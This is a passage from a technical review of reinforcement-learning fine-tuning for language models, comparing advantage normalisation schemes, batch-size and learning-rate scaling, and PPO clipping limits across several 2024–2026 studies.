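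Clipping changes this after the first update because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a good action whose true advantage is 2 and a bad one whose true advantage is −5. Adding 10 to both gives 12 and 5, which preserves their order but makes the bad action's advantage positive. They conclude that PPO would then make the bad action up to 20% more likely.

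When a shift makes both advantages positive in a problem with only two actions, the actions cannot both become more likely at once, but the shift does limit learning. Suppose the good action starts at a probability of 0.1 and the bad one at 0.9, with clipping at 0.2. With the true advantages, the objective keeps improving until the good action has risen to 0.28 and the bad one has fallen to 0.72. With the shifted advantages, the objective is best when the good action reaches 0.12. Above that, the good action's term is flat, and making the bad action less likely lowers the objective because its advantage is positive. Subtracting a batch mean can shift advantages in either direction, so it can loosen or tighten the limits that clipping sets.

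### The case for a steady scale

The size of a policy update depends on the learning rate and the gradient, and the size of the gradient depends on the advantages. These can vary widely between tasks, because a verifier may assign 1 or 10 to a correct answer and a learned reward model can output any number. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation puts them on the same scale across tasks, so a learning rate that works for one task is more likely to work for another.

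Normalisation also keeps the scale of the advantages steady during training. When the policy solves half of its problems, rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5. When it solves 95%, the standard deviation is 0.22, so without normalisation the typical advantage would shrink by more than half.

The optimiser already does part of this work. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Leaving out a tiny constant, it changes the parameter by

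$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every advantage is ten times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow tenfold and the change stays the same. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, make this point about AdamW. They add that it only partly absorbs a factor that varies from one iteration to the next. At their settings, $v$ mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, so it responds slowly when one batch has much larger advantages than its neighbours.

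Adam largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, so normalising advantages has less effect than the formula suggests. Normalisation still evens out differences between batches, and group normalisation changes how much each prompt counts. The scale of the advantages also matters if the loss includes another term, such as a KL penalty. Doubling the advantages then halves the penalty's relative weight, and Adam can't correct this because it rescales only the combined gradient.

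### When little is left to learn

The main argument against normalisation is that it keeps updates large at the end of training. Qi and colleagues argue that advantages and updates should both shrink towards zero as the policy approaches its best performance. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, which is also shrinking, scales them back up and turns estimation noise into a large training signal.

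Suppose three correct responses each earn a reward of 1, and the value model predicted 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The raw advantages are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. These differ only because of small errors in the value model, but normalisation turns the advantages into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. PPO then discourages the first response, which is correct, about as strongly as it would discourage a failure in a mixed batch.

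Qi and colleagues compared training with and without batch normalisation on their small set of easy problems, after making BPCO's fixes to clipping and the value model. Training ran for 1,500 rounds, each with 1,024 responses and four updates. Removing batch normalisation left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data. The largest advantages kept growing during training with normalisation but stayed small without it.

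Both versions learned the training problems, but the normalised one kept making large updates after there was little left to learn, and it overfitted, which fits the argument. When Qi and colleagues restored normalisation in a good run on their larger problem set, it did much less harm. They suggest this is because training had not yet converged, and they still recommend leaving normalisation out by default.

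With Adam, using raw advantages doesn't guarantee that updates will shrink towards zero. If the advantages shrink slowly over thousands of updates, Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v$, shrinks too, which restores much of the lost step size. Raw advantages do preserve the difference between a batch with real mistakes and the next one with almost none, while normalising them within each batch removes it.

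### Difficulty bias

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has drawn a separate objection, that it gives some prompts more weight than others. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, therefore subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division. The effect is easy to calculate for rewards of 1 and 0. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the group's standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

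and normalisation gives each right response $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of success on the prompt. The gradient of the log-probability averages $\nabla p / p$ over right responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. Adding up the group and averaging over all possible groups gives an expected update of

$$\frac{\text{mean}(s)}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

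The division makes the factor in front of $\nabla p$, which would otherwise be the same for every prompt, depend on the prompt's difficulty and the group size. The table compares the factor for easier prompts with that for a prompt the policy solves half the time.

| Responses per prompt | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 90% of the time | Solved 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
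| 8 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The same figures apply to prompts the policy solves 10% and 1% of the time. Group normalisation therefore gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts than maximising average accuracy would. This bias is absent with two responses per prompt, modest with eight, and substantial with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

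Nearly solved prompts usually have small gradients before the division, since the policy has little room to improve on them, so a larger factor doesn't make them dominate training. In the earlier example with eight responses, the advantages of the easier problem add up to 1.75 before the division, ignoring their signs, and those of the harder problem add up to 4. After the division, the totals are 5.3 and 8. The harder problem still has more influence, but its lead is proportionally smaller.

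REINFORCE++, another method from 2025, normalises over the whole batch. One version first subtracts each group's average reward, then divides by a standard deviation shared by all prompts, as in the third row of the first table. According to Hu and colleagues, the REINFORCE++ paper also showed that dividing by each group's standard deviation biases GRPO's advantage estimates. This is partly because the advantage and its divisor are both calculated from the same few rewards. A shared standard deviation depends much less on any one response.

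### A defence of scaling each prompt separately

Ge and colleagues argue that giving prompts different weights is useful because of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. The higher the curvature, the smaller the step needed to avoid overshooting. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of its rewards. They also prove a bound proportional to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, near the current policy. A standard rule sets the step size to 1 divided by the curvature, and dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards does roughly that.

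This leads to a better guaranteed rate of convergence when

$$\tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{average standard deviation} < 1$$

or in other words when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and iterations, is below 0.4. A prompt solved 20% or 80% of the time sits exactly at that limit. If the policy solved every prompt half the time throughout training, the left side would be 1.25 and the guarantee would be worse than without the division. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones.

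The proof makes three strong assumptions: each question has exactly one correct response, training uses the exact gradient, and learning from one prompt doesn't interfere with learning from another. The third assumption held approximately at the start of training but became less accurate later. The theorem also compares upper bounds on training time, which may not match the actual times.

The experiments are better evidence because they compare all three options with the same per-prompt baseline. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with eight responses per prompt and three random seeds.

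| Division | Easier GSM8K problems | Harder GSM8K problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% ± 0.6 | 84.2% ± 1.5 | 54.1% ± 1.3 |
| By the minibatch's standard deviation | 96.1% ± 0.5 | 85.3% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 1.1 |
| By each group's standard deviation | 97.2% ± 0.4 | 87.1% ± 1.2 | 58.3% ± 0.9 |

Scaling advantages separately for each prompt did best on all three tests, even though every method used the learning rate that worked best without scaling. The three methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. During that period, the answers in many groups were all right or all wrong, and the remaining groups had similar success rates, so their advantages would have been divided by similar numbers. A gap opened once success rates spread out. On the harder problems, the gap reached about 7 points by iteration 300, then narrowed to about 3.

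A 7-billion-parameter model that could solve 68% of its 256 training problems before training showed no such benefit. Its accuracy on those problems, averaged over the last three evaluations, was 86.1% without division, 85.9% with group scaling and 85.4% with minibatch scaling, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. In a run on harder problems, group scaling scored about 6 points higher than no division on AMC competition problems, but with only one seed per method.

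Ge and colleagues also propose a method, IS-GRPO, that keeps the scaling without the bias. It chooses prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as it would without the division. IS-GRPO also avoids wasting responses on problems that the policy always solves. On the 256 problems, it reached 87.1%, one percentage point higher than training without division.

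Mistral's *Magistral* compares normalising advantages over a minibatch, normalising them over each group and not normalising them. It reports no significant difference in benchmark accuracy or in how quickly responses grew longer. Mistral chose minibatch normalisation.

Several of Mistral's other choices probably made the differences small. It had removed problems that an earlier model always or never solved, which left fewer problems with extreme success rates, to which group scaling gives extra weight. It had also dropped the KL penalty, so rescaling the advantages could not change their weight relative to that penalty. In its later ablations each minibatch was the whole batch, and batches in the main run held between 2,000 and 8,000 responses. The standard deviation across so many responses changes slowly, and an optimiser like Adam cancels most of the effect of a slowly changing scale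 factor.

### The case for a shared scale

Hu and colleagues defend batch normalisation on theoretical grounds. SeeUPO, a method for training agents that act over several turns, compares several attempts at each task, as GRPO does, but updates the policy one turn at a time, starting with the last turn. Its inventors prove that, under idealised conditions, each round improves the policy and training converges on the best policy. They then examine which kinds of normalisation preserve this guarantee.

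During one update, the batch's mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers. Dividing the whole objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it, so they conclude that batch normalisation leaves the guarantee intact. Group normalisation divides each prompt's part of the objective by a different number, so their proof no longer works.

The argument about division is sound, but Hu and colleagues ignore clipping when they treat subtracting the batch mean as removing a constant from the objective. Their own example of the good and bad actions shows why clipping matters. The objection to group scaling is also weaker than it looks. If a policy could change its behaviour on each prompt independently, dividing one prompt's advantages by a positive number wouldn't change the best policy for that prompt either. The choice of scaling matters because a language model uses the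 same parameters for every prompt and has to trade off performance between prompts.

The experiments tested all three options with Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps, and on BFCL v4, which tests how well a model calls software functions over several turns. Scores are averages over four attempts per task.

| Normalisation | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 54.3% |
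| Group | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Batch | 63.6% | 58.0% |

Advantage normalisation added more than 20 points on AppWorld and about 4 on BFCL. Group and batch normalisation performed almost equally well, even though only batch normalisation is supposed to preserve the guarantee.

The convergence argument can't explain the gain from normalising. If dividing by a shared number leaves the best policy unchanged, normalising would make no difference when each update is solved fully. Real training takes only a few small steps towards that solution, so the scale of the advantages can matter. SeeUPO also uses a small KL penalty, whose relative weight depends on the size of the advantages. Hu and colleagues give one score for each setting, so some of the AppWorld gap may be chance, but it exceeds 20 points, which is hard to attribute entirely to chance.

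### Graded rewards and step rewards

When rewards are either 1 or 0, any group whose rewards vary contains both successes and failures. For eight responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies advantages by at most 3.0. Graded rewards have no such limit because they can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge to score writing and advice on a continuous scale. It compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with one whose rewards are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Group normalisation turns both into −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the quality gap in the first is ten times as large.

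A judge is also least reliable when responses are nearly tied. Weng and colleagues had their reward system score the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. With the judge alone, the advantage of a response changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that checked explicit requirements, such as length, reduced this to 11.8%. When scores are close, dividing by their standard deviation gives these reversals as much weight as a clear difference in quality.

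Weng and colleagues subtract the group mean and multiply by a fixed factor of 6, which keeps advantages at their usual size without enlarging near-ties. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method and ordinary group normalisation performed about equally at first, but the fixed multiplier later did better on both training reward and instruction following. This result is consistent with the argument against enlarging near-ties, though it is only one comparison.

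Small bonuses can cause the same problem in mathematics. Mistral's reward gives a correct, properly formatted answer 1.0 and adds 0.1 if the model reasons in the user's language. If all eight responses are correct but one mixes languages, seven receive 1.1 and the eighth receives 1.0. Group normalisation would give the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer receives when the other seven are right. Subtracting the mean alone would give it −0.09.

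Step rewards further complicate normalisation because advantages vary within a response as well as between responses. VPPO, which rewards the steps before the first error, averages the advantages within each response, then subtracts the mean of those averages from every token's advantage. Liu and colleagues considered also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, but decided against it because the results could become extreme.

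For example, suppose a group has four failed responses, with correct openings that make up 30%, 33%, 34% and 35% of their tokens. Each token in an opening has a value of 0.5, and the rest have a value of 0. The responses' averages are 0.15, 0.165, 0.17 and 0.175, with a mean of 0.165 and a standard deviation of 0.009. Subtracting the mean gives tokens in the openings +0.335 and the rest −0.165. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into about +36 and −18. The divisor is tiny because the four averages are nearly the same, even though the token values within each response differ a great deal.

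PPO with a value model can avoid this mismatch by calculating the standard deviation from all token advantages in the batch, so that the divisor reflects differences within responses. But one large step penalty can still raise the divisor and shrink every other advantage in the batch, including those from the final answer.

### Why one study needed it and another did better without it

The 2024 experiments and those of Qi and colleagues tested normalisation at opposite ends of training. In the 2024 experiments, baseline PPO was making a model worse at programming problems that it mostly failed. Large advantages there reflected real successes and failures, so the model had plenty to learn from and normalisation was unlikely to amplify pure noise. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the model could solve nearly all the problems by the end of training. Their weaker result on the larger set fits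 this explanation, since the model trained on that set still had more to learn.

The rest of the training setup also differed. In 2024, normalisation was the first fix applied to an unstable baseline. Qi and colleagues removed it after they had replaced PPO's clipping rule and corrected two faults in the value model. In 2024, normalisation may have compensated for problems that BPCO solves directly.

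Reward scale is another possible reason, though this is an inference that neither study tests. The 2024 code experiments used rewards of 10 or 0, while Qi and colleagues used 1 or 0 on their small set of problems. With Adam, a factor of ten should make little difference to the policy by itself. It could still matter through the value model, whose predictions must change much more to match the larger rewards.

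Suppose the value model starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and one program in five passes. With $\lambda = 1$, each passing program has a raw advantage of 10 and each failing one has 0, so PPO learns nothing directly from the failures. Normalisation changes these advantages to +2 and −0.5. In BPCO, a raw output of 0 means a prediction of 0.5, so a correct answer starts with an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one with −0.5, without normalisation. Repeating the 2024 experiments with rewards of 1 and 0, with and without normalisation, would show how much the scale mattered.

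## Batch size

Xu and colleagues also credited large batches with much of PPO's success on programming problems. After they added advantage normalisation, increasing the batch size from 64 raised a 34-billion-parameter model's APPS scores by 3 to 4 points. But changing the batch size usually changes other things too, such as the total number of rollouts in a run and the best learning rate, and any of these could explain the gain.

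### Several quantities with one name

In each round of training, the policy generates $G$ responses to each of $P$ prompts, for a total of $P \times G$ rollouts. The program can use them all for one update or split them into minibatches. By default, Xu and colleagues split 512 rollouts into four minibatches of 128.

If a minibatch is still too big for the processors' memory, the program splits it into microbatches, adds up their gradients, and updates the parameters only at the end. Microbatch size affects memory use and speed but not the update. *Magistral* describes microbatches with a fixed number of tokens, filled with the longest responses first. This cut padding, the blank tokens that even out lengths, by 19%.

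Papers use "batch size" for several of these quantities. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the number of prompts, so its batch of 32, with eight responses per prompt, contains 256 responses. For GRPO, the total number of responses seems to matter more than how they are divided among prompts. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model learned about as much per response from 128 prompts with eight responses each as from 64 prompts with sixteen. The two setups also performed about equally when the number of prompts in each was doubled.

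The division of rollouts between prompts and responses matters at the extremes. With the total fixed at 256 rollouts, Xie and colleagues found that test accuracy was 1 to 16 points higher with 32 prompts and eight responses to each than with 256 prompts and one response to each. GRPO needs several responses to each prompt for its baseline, whereas PPO can use a different prompt for every rollout.

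### Rare successes

Suppose a policy solves 5% of its problems and a verifier rewards only correct answers. A batch of 64 rollouts contains 3.2 successes on average, and about 4% of such batches contain none, since $0.95^{64} \approx 0.04$. A batch of 512 averages about 26 successes and almost never has fewer than ten.

Some of the problems in the 2024 experiments were harder than that. Before PPO, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.9% of APPS competition problems within five attempts, so a single attempt succeeded between 0.8% and 3.9% of the time. If a batch of 64 held only such problems, the chance of no successes would be between 8% and 60%. Including easier problems would lower that chance.

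When every rollout fails, the advantages reflect little except the value model's errors. A single success isn't much better, because PPO also reinforces the parts of that response that didn't help solve the problem. With 26 successes, the irrelevant parts differ between responses, so their effects on the update partly cancel.

For a given number of rollouts, rare success doesn't by itself make small batches worse. Eight batches of 64 contain, on average, the same 26 successes as one batch of 512, and if each update is small enough, the sampling noise averages out across the eight updates. Small batches do harm when the steps are too large for such noisy gradients, or when advantage normalisation has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation from a handful of successes.

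### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Each update uses the average gradient over $B$ examples. If the examples are independent, the variance of that average is $1/B$ of the variance for a single example. The typical error is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so a batch eight times larger makes it about 2.8 times smaller.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this stops being worth the cost. They compare the noise with the signal in a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

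$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient, and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the components of a single example's gradient. At a batch size of $B_{\text{noise}}$, the expected squared error of the batch gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient. This version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is unrealistic but allows the quantity to be measured with little compute.

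With the best possible step size, one update makes a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

of the progress that a noiseless gradient would allow. A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum, an equal one achieves 50%, and one ten times larger achieves 91%. Doubling a small batch nearly doubles the progress per update, while doubling a very large one mostly wastes computation.

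Over a whole run, the same formula gives a trade-off between using fewer updates and using fewer examples. The critical batch size is the turning point of this trade-off and should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over training.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Examples needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 | 1.25 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
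| Four times | 1.25 | 5 |

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on tasks from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2 with PPO. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 images for a simple model to more than 10 million observations for five-a-side Dota. The Dota figure is a lower bound because a full set of runs would have needed too much compute.

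"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (McCandlish et al., 2018) predicts larger gradient noise scales where rewards are sparse and tasks are long. Both conditions hold when a verifier gives one reward at the end of a long solution. The paper also reports that the critical batch size typically grows at least tenfold during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays roughly the same.

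Developers sometimes increase the batch size during training when they pretrain language models on ordinary text. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured an increase in OLMo 1B's critical batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), increasing the batch size to match gave OLMo 1B a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. Llama 3's developers increased the batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so the pattern may not carry over unchanged.

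### Comparing runs at equal samples

After 100 updates, a run with batches of 512 has used eight times as many rollouts as a run with batches of 64. If it scores higher, the extra data may be the only reason. A fair comparison therefore measures progress by total rollouts. It also adjusts the learning rate, because the best rate depends on the batch size.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, call an algorithm batch size-invariant if changing other settings can largely compensate for a change in batch size. With those settings adjusted, doubling the batch size gives about the same performance for the same number of examples, with half as many updates. This can hold only while the batch is well below the critical size.

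For plain gradient descent, the learning rate $\eta$ should grow in proportion to $B$. Two small steps and one step of twice the length end up in nearly the same place. Adam needs a gentler rule because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When noise dominates, that divisor shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the average useful movement per update grows as $\eta\sqrt{B}$. The same rollouts allow only $1/B$ as many updates, which makes the progress per rollout proportional to

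$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{B}}{B} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}$$

To keep this constant, the learning rate has to grow with the square root of the batch size. If the learning rate stays fixed while the batch size doubles, the run should need about 41% more rollouts to make the same progress.

Standard PPO also has two batch sizes, one for each update and one for each round of sampling. The policy at the start of a round generates the rollouts and is also the centre of the clipping range. Smaller rounds move that centre more often, so the policy can change more over the same number of rollouts. Hilton and colleagues separate the two roles by centring the range on a running average of recent policies.

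They tested a related algorithm with this change on 16 simple video games, cutting the batch size by a factor of 256. When they adjusted every setting, the average normalised final score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Adjusting Adam's learning rate mattered most, and without it training became highly unstable at the smallest batch sizes. Estimating the mean and standard deviation of the advantages over more rounds made no difference for large batches but mattered a lot for the smallest ones in some games.

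### Batches from 256 to 4,096 rollouts

Li and colleagues at Tencent ran the most direct test for language models in August 2026. They made one update per round, which largely avoids the clipping-range problem, and changed only the batch size and learning rate.

The PPO experiments used an internal model with 3 billion active parameters, a value model of the same size, and 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic, with one response per prompt. The learning rate was one millionth at a batch size of 512 rollouts and scaled with the square root of the batch size. Plotted against the number of rollouts, accuracy on held-out problems followed nearly the same curve for batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but the run with 4,096 departed from it.

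The policy's gradient began to shrink more slowly at the same point. If noise dominates, doubling the batch should cut the gradient's length to 0.71 of its previous value. Doublings up to 2,048 rollouts came close to this, but the last one cut the length only to 0.91. The value model's gradient hardly shrank at any batch size, which suggests that the two models may have different critical batch sizes.

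The PPO curves may agree partly because Li and colleagues did not count the rollouts from the first 30 rounds of each run, which trained only the value model. These came to 7,680 rollouts for the smallest batch and 61,440 for a batch of 2,048, so the larger batches may have started with better value models. Without that help, they might have fallen behind sooner.

The experiments tested GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight responses per prompt. The next table shows what it took to reach about 77% on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at each batch size. All runs used the same hardware.

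| Prompts per batch | Learning rate, in millionths | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.00 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not adjusted | 1.00 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

Training needed the same number of responses at batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 prompts, and 60% more at larger sizes. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without adjusting the learning rate increased the number of responses needed by 67%, somewhat more than the 41% that the square-root rule implies.

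These counts are coarse because Li and colleagues evaluated the model only at intervals. Accuracy at the checkpoints they counted ranged from 76.7% to 79.6%. The run with 2,048 prompts had the highest accuracy and had probably passed the 77% target earlier, so its 60% penalty is likely too high. The penalty for leaving the learning rate unchanged is more reliable because that run ended close to the target, at 77.4%.

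### Why larger batches saved time

The run with 1,024 prompts reached the target in 29% less time than the run with 128, although both used the same number of responses. The time was saved by generating text faster. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but a single read can produce the next token for every response in progress. In the PPO runs, raising the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts increased the collection time from 39 seconds to 68, so rollouts were collected 2.29 times as fast.

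Larger batches don't make training on the responses more efficient in the same way, because the program already processes many tokens at once. With GRPO, going from 128 prompts to 256 roughly doubled the time per update, from 101 seconds to 209. Generation also sped up less with GRPO, by a factor of 1.31 at 256 prompts and 1.36 at 512.

A larger batch saves time only if it raises the number of responses processed per hour by a larger percentage than the number needed. The run with an unadjusted learning rate processed 17% more responses per hour but needed 67% more in total, so it took 42% longer. Li and colleagues do not report how long PPO took to reach a target. The 2.29-fold speed-up applies only to generation, and the 29% saving was for GRPO.

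### Minibatches and out-of-date rollouts

*Magistral* separates the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates per batch. Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, using batches of 1,024 to 8,192 responses. With one update per batch, batch size had little effect on the training reward after a given number of prompts. Splitting each batch into more than two minibatches for separate updates lowered the reward.

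This is probably due to the age of the responses rather than the number of updates. Eight minibatches of 1,024 did worse than eight separate batches of 1,024, even though both give the same number of updates per response. By the eighth minibatch, the policy has changed seven times since the batch was complete, whereas with separate batches it generates new responses between updates.

Mistral's training became less stable with batches of 1,024 or fewer, but noisy gradients may not have been the cause. The system generated 4,096 responses at once while training continued, so with batches of 1,024, the policy changed about four times while a typical response was being written. Mistral therefore limited the number of responses in progress to twice the batch size and made one update per batch.

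These results are hard to reconcile with the 67% penalty. Mistral used a constant learning rate. If that means the same rate for every batch size, the model should have learned noticeably more slowly per response with larger batches, though their fresher responses may have offset this. "Constant" may also mean only that the rate did not decay within a run.

Using several minibatches per batch doesn't always harm training. InstructGPT's training used eight and Xu and colleagues used four, and both improved their models. Neither generated rollouts while updating the policy, so their rollouts were fresher when the updates began.

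### Larger batches with more data

Xie and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with GRPO and raised the batch size from 32 prompts to 128, with eight responses to each prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K, training problems | GSM8K, test problems | MATH, training problems | MATH, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +9 | +5 | +9 | +2 |
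| Llama-3.2-1B | +8 | −2 | +13 | +3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +5 | 0 | +5 | +1 |

They summarise the gain on test problems as 0 to 5 points, which overlooks the two-point loss for Llama on GSM8K. They also tracked progress by training round, so at any round the larger batch had used four times as many responses. That probably explains why accuracy rose so much more on the training problems, which the model had seen four times as often. They used a default learning rate of one millionth unless stated otherwise, and they describe no adjustment for batch size. The square-root rule would have doubled the rate, so it was probably too low for the larger batch. The experiment shows that quadrupling the batch and the data together improved accuracy only slightly on new problems, but it can't isolate the effect of batch size.

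Batch size can also determine whether PPO or GRPO performs better. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two over a wide range of batch sizes. On mathematics tasks, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. On tasks where agents worked in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

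A value model retains what it learned from earlier batches, which should help most when the current batch is small. Its bias doesn't shrink as batches grow, which may be why, in six of seven settings, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on value predictions. Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, so their results may not hold at others.

### Changing the size during training

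If the critical batch size grows during training, a fixed size will be too large early in a run or too small later. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) gives another reason to start with a small batch. A new policy changes quickly, so even a very precise gradient is soon out of date. Park's method measures how often the policy's preferred action has changed since an earlier version and enlarges the batch as the changes become rarer.

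Park compared batches that grew from 2,048 to 8,192 game steps with three fixed sizes and a schedule based on the noise scale, using ten Atari games. The growing batches had the highest average scores on five of the games, although Park reports eight in the text. Growing the batch also improved PPO on four simulated robot tasks. Park leaves language models to future work, and they may change much less drastically early in training.

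For its main model, Mistral instead cut the batch from about 8,000 responses to 4,000 and then 2,000, because responses grew longer during training and took up more memory. The model's score on AIME 2024 still rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, but without a second run at a constant batch size, nobody can tell whether shrinking the batch hurt performance.

### How much of the 2024 gain came from batch size

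Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the policy, 0.00001, alongside their default batch size of 512, and don't mention adjusting it for batches of 64. If they used the same rate for both, the square-root rule implies that it was about 2.8 times too high for the small batches. Hilton and colleagues found that small batches became highly unstable under this condition. The 2024 baseline behaved like an unstable run, making the fine-tuned model much worse at APPS.

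Failing to retune the learning rate for each batch size can make a larger batch look better or worse. Li and colleagues kept a learning rate chosen for the smaller batch, so the model learned too slowly with the larger one. Xu and colleagues probably kept a rate chosen for the larger batch, which would have put the smaller one at a disadvantage.

More data is a less likely explanation, because the paper's standard recipe fixes the number of passes over the problems. If the ablation followed that recipe, every batch size would have had the same number of rollouts, but the paper doesn't state that it did.

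Some of the benefit may still come from the larger batch itself, since lowering the learning rate doesn't improve normalisation statistics computed from only 64 rollouts.

I infer that an unsuitable learning rate could account for much, and possibly all, of the 3 to 4 points. The Tencent results support this only indirectly, because their smallest PPO batch was 256, and at that size PPO learned as well per rollout as it did at 2,048. A run with batches of 64, a learning rate of about 0.0000035 and the same total number of rollouts would test this explanation directly.

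## Limits on how far the model moves: clipping, the KL penalty and the reference model

PPO limits the policy's movement in two ways. Clipping limits how far each round moves the policy from the version that generated the rollouts, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model over the whole run. The third setting that Xu and colleagues recommended, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, loosens the second limit.

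*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng et al., 2023) identifies policy constraints as the key factor in making PPO work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024) lists more than 20 details that mattered in reproducing OpenAI's work on summarisation. Both studies used learned reward models. Later work on long reasoning with verifiers has loosened both the clipping and the KL penalty.

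### One ratio limit for every token

The usual upper limit of 1.2 lets one round raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a gain fifty times as large. The limit has no effect on a token at 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. If clipping strictly enforced the limit, a token would need 22 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, even if every round sampled and rewarded it.

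*DAPO* (2025) connects this to entropy collapse, in which the policy's responses to a prompt become nearly identical. Common tokens can easily become more common, while rare ones that might start a new line of reasoning stay rare. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, so the climb takes 16 rounds instead of 22. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it might let some tokens' probabilities fall to zero.

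This change kept the policy more varied and raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. *DAPO* added it early in a sequence of improvements that raised the score from 30% to 50% overall. The largest step, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. VAPO lost 14 points without the same change, but that test removed it from a finished recipe rather than adding it early.

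Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the changes in probability over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s_t)\big|$$

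This equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ for the one token it sampled, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. Their method, DPPO, instead limits the change in the sampled token's own probability:

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big| \le \delta$$

Like PPO, DPPO blocks an update only if the token's probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. The table shows how far each rule lets a token's probability move in one round, with DPPO's $\delta$ at 0.2.

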